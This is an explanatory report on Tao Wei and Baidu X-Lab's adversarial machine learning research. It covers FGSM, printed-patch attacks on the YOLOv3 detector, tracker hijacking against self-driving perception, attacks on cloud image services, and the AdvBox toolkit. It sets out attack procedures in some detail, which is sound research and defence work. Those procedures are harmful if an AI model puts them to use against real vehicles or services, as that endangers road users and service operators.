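# Tao Wei and Baidu X-Lab's research on adversarial machine learning and AI security

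## What did Tao Wei's team at Baidu study, and what is an adversarial example?

Tao Wei (韦韬, also known as Lenx Wei) is a Chinese computer security researcher. In the late 2010s he was chief security scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company that also develops the self-driving platform Apollo, and he ran its security research group, X-Lab. Part of the group worked on adversarial machine learning, the study of how an attacker can make a trained model give wrong answers and how a defender can prevent it. They attacked software that finds objects in camera images, software that follows those objects from frame to frame, and image-recognition services that large companies sell online. They also released AdvBox, an open-source toolkit for such attacks.

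### Tao Wei and X-Lab

Wei's first paper on fooling a vision model appeared in 2019, more than a decade after the first entry in his publication list, dblp's *Tao Wei 0002*, which dates from 2006. His earlier papers covered decompilers, integer overflows, phishing pages and Android flaws. (dblp is a computer science bibliography, and the number distinguishes him from others with the same name, one of whom works at Ping An Technology in Shenzhen.) He was an associate professor at Peking University and a visiting project scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where, according to InfoconDB's *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao*, he helped organise BitBlaze, a group that analysed programs in their compiled form. By 2014 he had moved to the American security company FireEye, where he led research on mobile security, according to a speaker page of that time, Black Hat's *Tao Wei*. Later biographies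 omit this job. HITB GSEC's *Dr. Tao Wei*, from 2019, goes straight from Peking University to Baidu, which could lead a reader to date his arrival at Baidu too early.

The exact dates of Tao Wei's time at Baidu are undocumented. A press release of 9 August 2016, PR Newswire's *Baidu Blue-Lotus Finishes 2nd at DEFCON, Shows China's Strength in Network Security* (2016), describes him as working at X-Lab, where he and his colleague Yulong Zhang had found a flaw that gave an intruder full control of Pebble smartwatches. He therefore joined between 2014 and August 2016. Black Hat's speaker page, *Tao Wei*, lists him at "X-Lab, Baidu USA" for a 2018 talk, and the HITB GSEC biography lists him as head of the lab in 2019. He later moved to Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, but no reliable source dates the move. In September 2026 he was chairman of 蚂蚁密算 (Ant Cryptography), a company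 that sells computing on encrypted data, according to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁密算韦韬：企业AI进不了生产，卡点不在模型*. A video published the following month, 赛博对话's *韦韬：AI 账号泄露 比银行卡被盗更可怕* (2026), also introduced him as a guest professor at Peking University.

X-Lab had two lines of research. Zhong, Jia and colleagues, in *Perception Deception*, the slides of a talk at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2018, labelled them AI security and system security. Much of the system work dealt with memory safety. Programs in older languages such as C can read or write outside the memory that belongs to them, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades; Wei had co-written a survey of the problem, *Eternal War in Memory*, in 2013. Three of the lab's open-source projects come up again and again in his biographies:

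- Rust SGX SDK protects code and data inside an enclave, a region of memory that an Intel processor seals off even from the operating system, by letting programmers write the enclave's code in Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors.
- MesaLock Linux protects the everyday programs of a Linux system from the same errors, by replacing tools written in C with tools written in memory-safe languages.
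- OpenRASP protects web applications: it runs inside the application server and checks database queries and file accesses as they happen, so that it can block, for instance, an attempt to smuggle commands into a database.

According to InfoconDB's biography of Wei, he initiated and directed these projects. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, so this is probably his own description. The evidence is firmer for Rust SGX SDK, since dblp lists him as a co-author on both the 2017 poster that introduced it and the full paper in 2019.

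On the AI side, Zhenyu (Edward) Zhong and Yunhan Jia worked on object detection and tracking. Liu Yan headed the AI security team and started AdvBox, according to InfoconDB's *Liu Yan (Dou Goodman)*. He publishes as Dou Goodman, which has caused some confusion about who did what. The AdvBox paper lists Goodman with an e-mail address that begins "liu.yan".

Wei co-authored the 2018 Black Hat talk on object detectors with Zhong, Jia and Weilin Xu. He also co-authored *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a paper on hijacking object trackers that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, and two papers from 2019. One is a study of cloud image services, whose longer version lists only Goodman and Wei as authors, and the other deals with altered images that carry over from one vision task to another. Wei is listed last on all four works, which is the usual place for the head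 of a group and doesn't show how much of the technical work he did. He is not an author of *ADVBOX* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020), whose five authors are all from X-Lab. Its bibliography omits Wei and Zhong from the author list of the tracking paper, although dblp includes both.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, usually in a way that doesn't fool a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in image-recognition networks in 2013 and reported it in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. In one case, a network labelled an altered picture of a school bus an ostrich, though any person would still see a school bus. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled a second network that had been trained separately.

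Goodman and colleagues give the definition in symbols. Let F be the model, which assigns a label to every input, and let O be a clean image that F labels correctly. The attacker looks for an altered image ADV such that

F(ADV) ≠ F(O) and D(ADV, O) < ε.

D is the distance between the two images, and ε (epsilon), the attacker's budget, is the limit on that distance. Without the limit, even an unrelated picture would count as an adversarial example if the model gave it a different answer.

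In the slightly different version of the problem in the Black Hat slides, the attacker first chooses the wrong label t that the model should give, then looks for the smallest change δ (delta) that produces it while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Security researchers call this a targeted attack. It is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. The difference matters for a car because it is worse for the software to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign than for a slightly different stop sign.

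Whether a change counts as small depends on the choice of D, and most of the literature uses one of three distances. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. L-infinity is the largest change in any single pixel. The table shows all three distances for two alterations of a grey image of 10,000 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

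| Distance | Faint haze: every pixel moves by 0.02 | Four pixels go from black to white | Attack shown in the Black Hat slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10,000 | 4 | JSMA |
| L2 | 2 | 2 | CW2 |
| L-infinity | 0.02 | 1 | FGSM |

The two alterations are equally large by L2, but the haze is 2,500 times larger by L0 and 50 times smaller by L-infinity. Attacks designed for different distances therefore alter images in different ways. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, finds the pixels that most influence the model's answer and changes only those, often drastically. CW2, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, spreads small changes over many pixels. It searches for the altered image x′ that minimises the squared L2 distance from the original plus a penalty, c · f(x′), where f is high until the model gives the answer the attacker wants and c sets the penalty's weight.

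None of the three distances is a good measure of what people notice. Goodman and colleagues say that D captures the "semantic similarity" of two images, but this overstates what the formula does, since it compares pixels one by one. Turning a photograph by a few degrees or brightening it slightly changes nearly every pixel, so the distance is large even though the content is the same. X-Lab later exploited this mismatch in its study of cloud services.

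### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the simplest of the three attacks and the best one for seeing why adversarial examples exist. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published it in 2014. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from a given label. During training, engineers adjust the model's parameters to bring the loss down. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image:

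1. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss for the correct label.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This yields one number per pixel, which tells how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became brighter.
3. The attacker throws away the size of each number and keeps only its sign, plus or minus.
4. Each pixel moves by the same amount ε, up where the sign is plus and down where it is minus.
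5. The attacker cuts off any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

The formula is x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x). The Black Hat slides have a minus instead of the plus because they use the targeted version, in which the attacker wants to lower the loss for a chosen label t.

Step 3 can discard the size of the gradient, even though it shows which pixels matter most, because the L-infinity limit lets each pixel move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. The best plan is therefore to move every pixel by the full ε, including those that matter little.

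A linear model shows how small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and the weights average 0.01 in absolute value. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by an average of only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. If the model converts the score into a probability with the standard logistic formula, a drop from +1 to −1 reduces the probability it assigns to the right answer from 73% to 27%.

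Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. This is why a model can classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail on a deliberate change that is no stronger than the grain. Large images are no safer, because with weights of the same average size, more pixels allow a bigger total change.

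Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, and the success of a one-step attack is decent evidence for that. The gradient still changes as the image changes, so a single step can fail. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), both of which AdvBox includes, take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

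### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

An attacker needs the model's structure and parameters to compute a gradient. An attack that uses this knowledge is called a white-box attack. X-Lab's target in the 2018 talk was YOLOv3, an object detector (a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class). Its structure and parameters were online, so anyone could attempt a white-box attack on it.

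In the black-box setting, a company rents out image recognition but keeps its model private, so outsiders can only send in pictures and read the answers. An attacker can estimate the model's gradient by sending many slightly different pictures, but this costs money and may attract attention. The attacker can instead build an adversarial example on their own model and hope it also fools the company's, since Szegedy and colleagues had seen such examples carry over from one model to another.

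A physical attack changes an object in the world, for example with a printed pattern, without editing the image file. It can be white-box or black-box. Zhong and colleagues wanted to use physical attacks because FGSM, JSMA and CW2 may alter any pixel in the picture, including those that show the sky or a tree. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car has no access to the file that its camera produces and cannot repaint the sky.

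Other researchers had already shown that adversarial examples could work in the physical world. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. The same year Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face-recognition models with printed spectacle frames, and X-Lab later borrowed their method for keeping to colours that a printer can reproduce. The closest forerunner was *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), in which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. This was a white-box attack on a model that only had to name a sign already cropped out of the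 picture. X-Lab took on a harder target, the object detector, which first has to find the sign in a full street scene.

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, is a printed or pasted area that contains the whole alteration. The attacker can use any printable colour inside the patch but changes nothing outside it, so a small change now means a small area rather than a slight change to each pixel. Anyone standing in front of the sign can see the patch. Eykholt and colleagues made theirs look like graffiti, and X-Lab proposed a company logo in its slides.

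## Can a printed pattern mislead the camera system of a self-driving car?

A printed pattern can mislead an object detector if the attacker knows the model and controls the scene. To mislead a car's whole camera system, the attacker must also fool the software that tracks objects from frame to frame, and there is much weaker evidence that printed patterns can do this. X-Lab covered attacks on detectors in its Black Hat Europe talk of 6 December 2018 and attacks on trackers in a paper the following year.

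### How YOLOv3 finds an object

YOLOv3 resizes every picture to 416 by 416 pixels and passes it through 147 layers with 62 million parameters. It divides the picture into three grids, with 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells. The coarse grid is used to detect large objects and the fine one small objects. Each cell predicts three possible outlines of an object, each starting from an anchor box, which is a template with a fixed width and height. The grids have 3,549 cells in total, so the model produces 10,647 candidate boxes for every picture, and nearly all of them are useless.

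Each candidate consists of 85 numbers. Four of them set the box's position and size. The fifth, objectness, estimates whether the box contains anything at all, and the other 80 are confidences for the 80 classes in the training data, such as person, car and stop sign. The horizontal position and the width come from these formulas:

centre = σ(t₁) + column of the cell, width = template width × e^t₂

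Here t₁ and t₂ are outputs of the network. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the centre of a box stays inside its cell. The exponential stretches or shrinks the template. The software then discards boxes with low scores and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps the best one.

Zhong and colleagues had two aims, object fabrication and object vanishing. Fabrication makes the detector report something that isn't there, either anywhere in the picture or at a chosen place and size. Vanishing makes a class of object, such as stop signs, disappear from the results. Vanishing seems harder in theory, because one high-scoring box is enough to create a false object, while a real one disappears only when every candidate box that covers it scores below the threshold.

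When an attacker tries to fabricate a car, the detector may start with a confidence of only 0.01% that a box on an empty stretch of road contains one. The sigmoid is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.0001, so the gradient that should guide the attacker is nearly zero. Weilin Xu, a doctoral student who began the work as an X-Lab intern, explained in *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars*, a 2018 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, that the attacker can skip the sigmoid and push up the raw number that goes into it.

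### Getting a pattern through the printer and the camera

Any change an attacker makes on the street reaches the system through a camera, which has limited resolution, distorts colours and produces random noise. These effects would erase a faint pattern of the kind that FGSM computes.

X-Lab therefore altered only a patch. Its program resized the flat pattern, tilted it into perspective and pasted it into a photograph of the scene. Each of these operations has a gradient, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel of the flat pattern affects the detector's output, improve the pattern in many small steps and print the result.

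Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. To show this, the team printed a palette of 32 by 21 colours on an office machine and photographed it with a phone. They addressed the problem with the non-printability score of Mahmood Sharif and colleagues. For each pixel, the program measures how far its colour is from every colour the printer can produce and multiplies these distances together. The product is zero if the pixel's colour matches any printable one and grows as the colour moves away from all of them. The program adds up the products for all pixels to get a penalty, which it lowers while improving the attack.

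People can't place a patch on a car with pixel accuracy, and a moving camera views it from changing angles. X-Lab therefore applied a new random shift and tilt in each round of the optimisation, so that a pattern that worked from only one exact viewpoint would lose its advantage in the next round. The slides contrast this with expectation over transformation, an established method that optimises a pattern's average success over a range of distortions. The two methods differ little, since programs usually estimate that average by drawing random distortions.

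The program also penalised total variation, the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. This smooths the pattern. From a distance, several pixels of the patch fall on one pixel of the camera, so a fine black-and-white checkerboard blurs into grey, while broad areas of colour remain visible.

The only advice in the slides for dealing with changing light is "Get a stable environment". This is a condition for the demonstration, and an attacker on a public road could not count on it.

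The talk ended with a demonstration, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that someone with "a careful setup" can deceive a detector. The slides give no success rate or number of trials, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. Kevin Eykholt's group, known for its stop-sign stickers, published rates for an older detector, YOLOv2, in *Physical adversarial examples for object detectors* (2018). The detector missed the altered stop signs in over 85% of video frames in the laboratory. Outdoors, it missed them in 72.5% of frames with a full poster and 63.5% with stickers.

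### Why hiding an object from the detector is not enough

A detector that misses a stop sign in 72.5% of frames still finds it in the rest, which matters because a self-driving car doesn't act on single frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examines the next stage, multiple object tracking, which links the detector's boxes from successive frames into a path for each object.

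The tracker they attacked keeps a position and a velocity for every object. When a new frame arrives, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, uses the velocity to predict where the object should now be. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing. The filter then corrects each prediction:

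new position = K × detected position + (1 − K) × predicted position

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how noisy the engineers assumed the detections would be when they configured the filter. The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way.

Two thresholds protect the tracker from a detector's occasional mistakes. The tracker starts a track only after the detector finds a new object in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It drops a track only after R consecutive frames without a match, so brief misses don't end the track. For video at 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues took R = 60 and H = 6 from earlier work. An attacker who only erases a car from the detector's output would have to do so for two seconds, and a single correct detection would reset the count.

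They concluded that such an attack needs a success rate above 98%, since even 59 successes in 60 frames are too few. They did not calculate the odds of an unbroken run. The table below gives those odds, assuming that success in one frame is independent of success in the next.

| Success rate per frame | Chance of 60 successes in a row | Chance of 5 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | about 3 in a billion | 19% |
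| 90% | 0.2% | 59% |
| 98% | 30% | 90% |
| 99.8% | 89% | 99% |

The first row corresponds to the best road test that Jia and colleagues cited, with a car at a steady 30 km/h. Real frames are not independent, because a patch that works from one angle will probably still work a thirtieth of a second later. Long runs are therefore more likely than the table suggests, but the argument is still sound at R = 60.

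It is weaker for the last column. Jia and colleagues noted that real systems usually use smaller values than recommended, so they also tested R = 5 and H = 2. With R = 5, a good attack on the detector alone could often delete a track.

### Tracker hijacking

Instead of waiting for a track to expire, the attacker can steer it away from its object. Jia and colleagues called this tracker hijacking. It works as follows:

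1. The patch makes the detector lose the real box around the target car.
2. In the same frame, the patch produces a false box of similar shape, shifted slightly in the direction the attacker wants.
3. The false box still overlaps the prediction enough for the tracker to match the two, and the filter interprets the shift as movement.
4. The attack stops and the detector finds the car again, but the track has moved too far away to match it.

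As an illustration, suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3. A false box 50 pixels to the left has an overlap of 50/150 = 0.33, which is just enough. If K is 0.8, the track jumps 40 pixels to the left. If the filter also adds a leftward speed of 20 pixels per frame, the next prediction is 60 pixels from the real car. The overlap is then 40/160 = 0.25, so the tracker no longer matches the car to its own track. With half the jump and half the speed, the prediction is off by only 30 pixels and the overlap is 0.54. The tracker then matches the car again and the track moves back toward it, so the attacker needs another frame.

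The program places the false box by moving it step by step in the chosen direction and stopping at the last position where the tracker would still match it. The box must also overlap the patch, because a patch most strongly affects the area around it. A second program then computes the pattern by minimising the sum of two losses, one for erasing the real box and another, weighted by λ, for creating the false one. The second loss is needed only in the first attacked frame, which gives the track its false velocity.

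The effects continue after the attack ends. A patch on a parked car can make its track drift into the road, where the planning software registers a vehicle cutting in. At R = 60 this false track lasts two seconds, long enough to trigger an emergency stop. A patch on the car ahead can make its track drift off the road, and the system then doesn't track the real car until it has detected it six more times, which takes 0.2 seconds. Jia and colleagues warned that the second case could cause a crash, but they did not simulate one, and at 50 km/h a car travels less than three metres in that time. At R = 5 and H = 2, the false track would last a sixth of a second and the gap in tracking a fifteenth.

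The researchers drew 100 clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos, and picked 20 by hand, ten for each scenario. In each clip, they marked a target vehicle and a small area on its back for the patch. They used YOLOv3 as the detector. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could not match the target's box to any existing track after the attack stopped.

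Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average. When the attack covered three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for the Black Hat talk's patch attack that only erased the target. The erasing attack sometimes succeeded because the camera car turned while the target was missing, which made the prediction wrong. Making a parked car appear to move into the road took fewer frames than making a moving car appear to leave it, because a parked car already drifts sideways in the picture as the camera passes.

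With a single attacked frame, the success rate was 50% when the filter's noise setting was 0.1 and 30% when it was 0.01. This is odd, because a higher value makes the filter rely less on detections, which the authors wrote makes hijacking slightly harder. Twenty clips may be too few to show which setting is easier to attack, since each clip counts for five percentage points.

The attack required white-box access to YOLOv3, and Jia and colleagues tested it only on recorded video from one camera, without printing a patch or driving a car. They expected the method to carry over to physical patches, with the same remedies for colour and viewing angle as in the Black Hat talk. This is doubtful because the method computes a new pattern for each attacked frame and then assumes that the detector recovers, while a printed patch cannot change 30 times a second or disappear after the attack.

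The version published at the ICLR conference, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020), reports the same results. It drops the word "First" from the subtitle and adds a paragraph on scope, which explains that the researchers chose box overlap as the matching rule partly because two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, use it. It also adds Hao Chen of the University of California, Davis, to the author list and changes Tao Wei's affiliation from Baidu to Peking University.

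### Later tests of the attack

The figure of nearly 100% counts only frames in which the attack on the detector has already worked. It therefore measures how fragile the tracker is once the false box exists, but not whether a patch can produce that box.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the second point in *ControlLoc*. They wrote that the original evaluation had set the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of taking them from the detector's output. When they rebuilt the patch method from the original paper's appendix, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and in none of the physical ones. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-authored both papers, which makes a simple misunderstanding of the method less likely. However, a poor result for the earlier method also makes the team's new attack look better.

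In *ControlLoc*, an earlier version of the study, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain the failure. The two losses work against each other. When λ was low, the target's box disappeared, and when it was high, the box stayed put or several boxes appeared. Their own program handles the losses in turn, first making the intended box appear and the real one disappear, then adjusting the new box's position and shape. It also searches for the best place for the patch, which raised the success rate from 20% at random places on the car's rear to 85%. Across four detectors and four trackers, the improved attack had an average success rate of 98.1% in digital tests. Jia and colleagues were therefore right about the weakness in trackers, even though their patches could seldom exploit it.

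The two versions of *ControlLoc* differ on whether a printed patch is enough. In 2024 Ma and colleagues reported a 77.5% success rate with printed patches, 29 inches square, on the back of a real car. The rate was 85% on the sunlit roof of a parking structure and 70% in the dimmer interior, so lighting, which X-Lab had held steady, affects the result. In 2025 Ma and colleagues called static printed patches insufficient, because the attacker first has to shift a box and then make the surrounding ones disappear. They instead hid the pattern in four or five frames of an advertisement shown on a monitor, and reached 79%. A screen is the more credible threat, because the later version has been through review at a major security conference and fits the mechanics of the attack better.

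Results on other trackers also cast doubt on the claim that hijacking is far better than erasing. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, tried both on videos of pedestrians. Against ByteTrack, a newer tracker, hijacking succeeded in 58.66% to 81.89% of cases across three datasets and needed about seven to eight frames. Erasing did slightly better on all three, succeeding in 61.93% to 85.09% of cases. The tests were not designed to favour either method, but they covered only people whose paths crossed, where a tracker that loses one person can easily switch to someone nearby. A tracker following cars on an open road has fewer chances to make that switch.

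Defenders have had some success by checking tracks against other evidence in the picture. *VOGUES*, a system built by Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), looks for an object's parts, such as a car's wheels, roof and bumpers, and raises an alarm if they are no longer where the track is. It detected 99.49% of digital attacks and 93.88% of physical ones by attackers who did not know about it, with a false alarm rate of 1.78% in driving scenes. An attacker who knows about the check has to move the parts as well as the box. Muller and colleagues found that this took perturbations 49.9% stronger than those in an ordinary attack, beyond what earlier researchers' physical methods could achieve.

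## How did X-Lab test commercial image services, and what can AdvBox test?

The models behind commercial image services are private, unlike YOLOv3, and customers see only labels with confidence scores. Goodman and Wei (2019) argued in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* that keeping a model in the cloud gives "a (false) sense of security". They tested this on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, an American image-recognition company.

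### Simple changes to 100 cats

The usual black-box methods have practical drawbacks. One earlier attack that Goodman and Wei cite needed 104,342 queries per picture on average, and few open-source models can serve as substitutes for tasks such as recognising pornography. Goodman and Wei instead used changes that take a few lines of ordinary image-processing code:

- Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount.
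- Salt-and-pepper noise makes 1% to 4% of the values fully dark or fully bright.
- Rotation turns the picture by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees.
- Monochromatisation keeps only the red, green or blue channel, or makes the picture grey.

They took 100 photographs of cats from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. An attack succeeded if the service's top label was anything other than "cat".

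| Service | Unaltered cats labelled correctly | Success of simple changes | Success of blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

Microsoft's service got 42 cats wrong before anyone altered the pictures. Goodman and Wei do not mention excluding these pictures, so the attack itself probably accounts for only 58 of the 100 successes. The other three services made too few mistakes at the start for this to matter much. For example, the attack must have made Google's service misclassify at least 95 of the 97 cats it had recognised. Amazon's did much better than the rest against the simple changes, and Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon cleans up pictures before classifying them. With 100 pictures, the figure of 54% has a margin of error of about ten percentage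 points.

The scoring rule may have made the services look worse than they were. Each service has its own vocabulary, and Goodman and Wei do not explain how they scored a vaguer answer such as "animal". This might explain why Microsoft did so badly on ordinary photographs. It might also be why X-Lab fooled Google's service by corrupting at most 4% of a picture, while Hossein Hosseini and colleagues had earlier needed to corrupt 14.25% on average.

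Some of the noise was also strong. Goodman and Wei measured picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change), and gave 20 to 40 decibels as the usual range. They set the variance of the Gaussian noise between 0.05 and 0.20, presumably on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Even a variance of 0.05 shifts a typical pixel value by 0.22, which gives a PSNR of about 13 decibels, well below that range. Their formula squares the setting, which would make the noise weaker, but the strongest noise would still give a PSNR of only 14 decibels.

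### Blending in a second picture

Goodman and Wei's own invention, image fusion, blends the cat with a background picture full of fine detail:

altered picture = α × cat + (1 − α) × background

The attack succeeded almost every time when α was between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning the cat supplied only 10% to 20% of the final picture. At α = 0.2, the blend keeps 20% of the cat's contrast and 80% of the background's. Goodman and Wei wrote that people can still make out the cat, but they did not test this on anyone, and a service that names the background has arguably given the better answer. They also show a half-and-half blend for which none of Clarifai's labels related to the cat. That is more convincing, but it is one example, and the success rate fell as α rose.

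### Did secrecy fail?

The study is good evidence that the services were fragile, but weaker evidence that secrecy had failed to protect them, because noise and rotation can fool public models too. A follow-up without Wei, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020), tested the effect of secrecy more directly. Goodman retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, a public image classifier, using the service's own labels for the pictures under attack. Goodman then ran projected gradient descent on this substitute, with an extra term in the loss that pushed the features of the altered picture away from those of the original.

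The altered pictures fooled the services over 90% of the time and took two queries each. Their PSNR stayed above 20 decibels, so the changes were much fainter than most of the noise in the earlier study. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Hao, 2020), a set of slides from the same team, reported that examples computed on several standard models together fooled Amazon, Google and Clarifai less than half the time. Asking the service for a few labels therefore seems to help a great deal. However, Goodman again used 100 cat pictures and reported the same 42 errors by Microsoft, so it is unclear how well the method works on other subjects.

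### Defences on a model with four classes

Goodman and Wei could not retrain the companies' models, so they tested defences on a model of their own. They trained VGG19, a standard network, to distinguish cats, tench, goldfish and white sharks, using 1,300 pictures of each for training and 50 for testing.

One defence was data augmentation, which adds altered pictures to the training set. Goodman and Wei rotated pictures by random angles, turned half of them grey, and flipped and cropped them. The other defence was filtering each picture before classification. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and it worked best against Gaussian noise. A median filter uses the middle value of the surroundings instead, which removes isolated extremes, so it is better against salt-and-pepper noise.

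| Attack | Accuracy without defences | Accuracy with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50% | 95% |
| Monochromatisation | 40% | 80% |
| Blending | 25% | 40% |

With augmentation, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. The difference is two of the 200 test pictures, too few to tell whether augmentation caused the drop. The figures also don't include the effect of the filters. The Gaussian filter covered a window 29 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, and that much blurring could erase details that a service with thousands of labels needs.

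Three of the four classes are fish, so the cat is easy to pick out. The undefended model was right on 25% of blended pictures, the same as random guessing. The defences raised this to 40%, but Goodman and Wei admitted that they knew of no effective protection against blending.

### One altered picture for several tasks

Wei also co-authored a subtler black-box attack, described in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019). It aims to fool several kinds of vision software with one altered picture, since a website may check uploads for both sexual content and advertising text. The attack runs a picture through a public classifier up to a middle layer and measures the standard deviation of that layer's output. It then adjusts the picture in small steps to reduce that deviation, without changing any pixel value by more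 than 16 of the 255 brightness steps. As the output values become more alike, later layers have less information for telling objects apart. The attack needs no labels or task-specific loss, and it works across tasks because most vision models extract similar features in their early layers. Jia and colleagues tested it on Google's services with 100 pictures per data set. Accuracy fell to 23% for labels, 35% for explicit images and 4.1% for words read from images. The better of two earlier attacks reduced accuracy to 39%, 57% and 15.9%. Jia and colleagues treated Google's answers for the unaltered pictures as correct, so Google's existing errors do not inflate these results.

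In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, a longer study that Wei did not co-author, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) extended the test to public object detectors and to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Detectors scored 52% lower under this attack than under the best earlier one, and segmentation models scored 31% lower.

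### What AdvBox contains

AdvBox packages such attacks for other people's models. Goodman and colleagues built it from three main components:

- The model component connects to a network and returns its predictions and gradients. It supports PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own framework for building neural networks, as well as rivals such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.
- The attack component searches for an alteration, and some attacks adjust their own settings to find a small one.
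- The adversary component stores the original picture, any target label and the altered picture, and checks whether the model now gets it wrong.

This division lets the same attack code work on models from different frameworks. Baidu acknowledges on the repository's front page that AdvBox is "inspired and based on FoolBox v1", an earlier open-source library from the University of Tübingen.

The six attacks in the AdvBox paper are FGSM, its multi-step relatives BIM and PGD, JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which looks for the shortest path to a different label. In the toolkit's guide, Baidu lists ten, among them two black-box attacks, but leaves out PGD. The paper and the guide agree on six defences:

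- Feature squeezing rounds pixel values to fewer brightness levels. Weilin Xu, the former X-Lab intern who worked on the YOLOv3 attack, co-invented it.
- Spatial smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours.
- Label smoothing trains the model toward, say, 90% confidence in the right label instead of 100%.
- Gaussian augmentation adds noisy pictures to the training set.
- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to it.
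- Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones.

### A test from start to finish

Baidu's guide includes a complete black-box test that requires no programming:

1. The user starts a local server that runs SqueezeNet, a small public image classifier. The server accepts pictures and returns scores, much as a commercial service does.
2. The user gives the server's address to AdvBox's command-line tool. The default test picture is a mug.
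3. The tool starts a local search. It changes some pixels, observes how the scores respond and concentrates on the pixels that matter most. By default it changes five per round, looks nearby for the next ones and stops after 200 rounds at the latest.
4. On the third try the top label is still number 504, which is "coffee mug" in ImageNet's list. On the fourth it is 463, "bucket".
5. The tool reports success and saves the altered picture. The whole run takes 100 seconds.

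The log gives the winning label a probability of only about 0.15% on the third try, barely above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. The program may have converted the scores into probabilities twice, in which case the model's real confidence in the mug was about 40%. This doesn't affect the change of label, but a user who took the 0.15% at face value would think the model was guessing.

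One successful attack on one picture shows little about how robust a model is in general. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) wanted a broader comparison. They wrote in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* that AdvBox and the other main toolkits of the time did not fully support their evaluation, partly because the toolkits lacked some of the attacks they needed.

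### Perceptron

X-Lab's companion project, Perceptron, measures how much a picture has to change before a model fails. The user chooses a model, a type of change and a definition of failure, and the program searches for the smallest change that causes that failure. In one example from the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's documentation, failure means that YOLOv3 no longer finds a car in a photograph. Other tests use blur, rotation or simulated bad weather.

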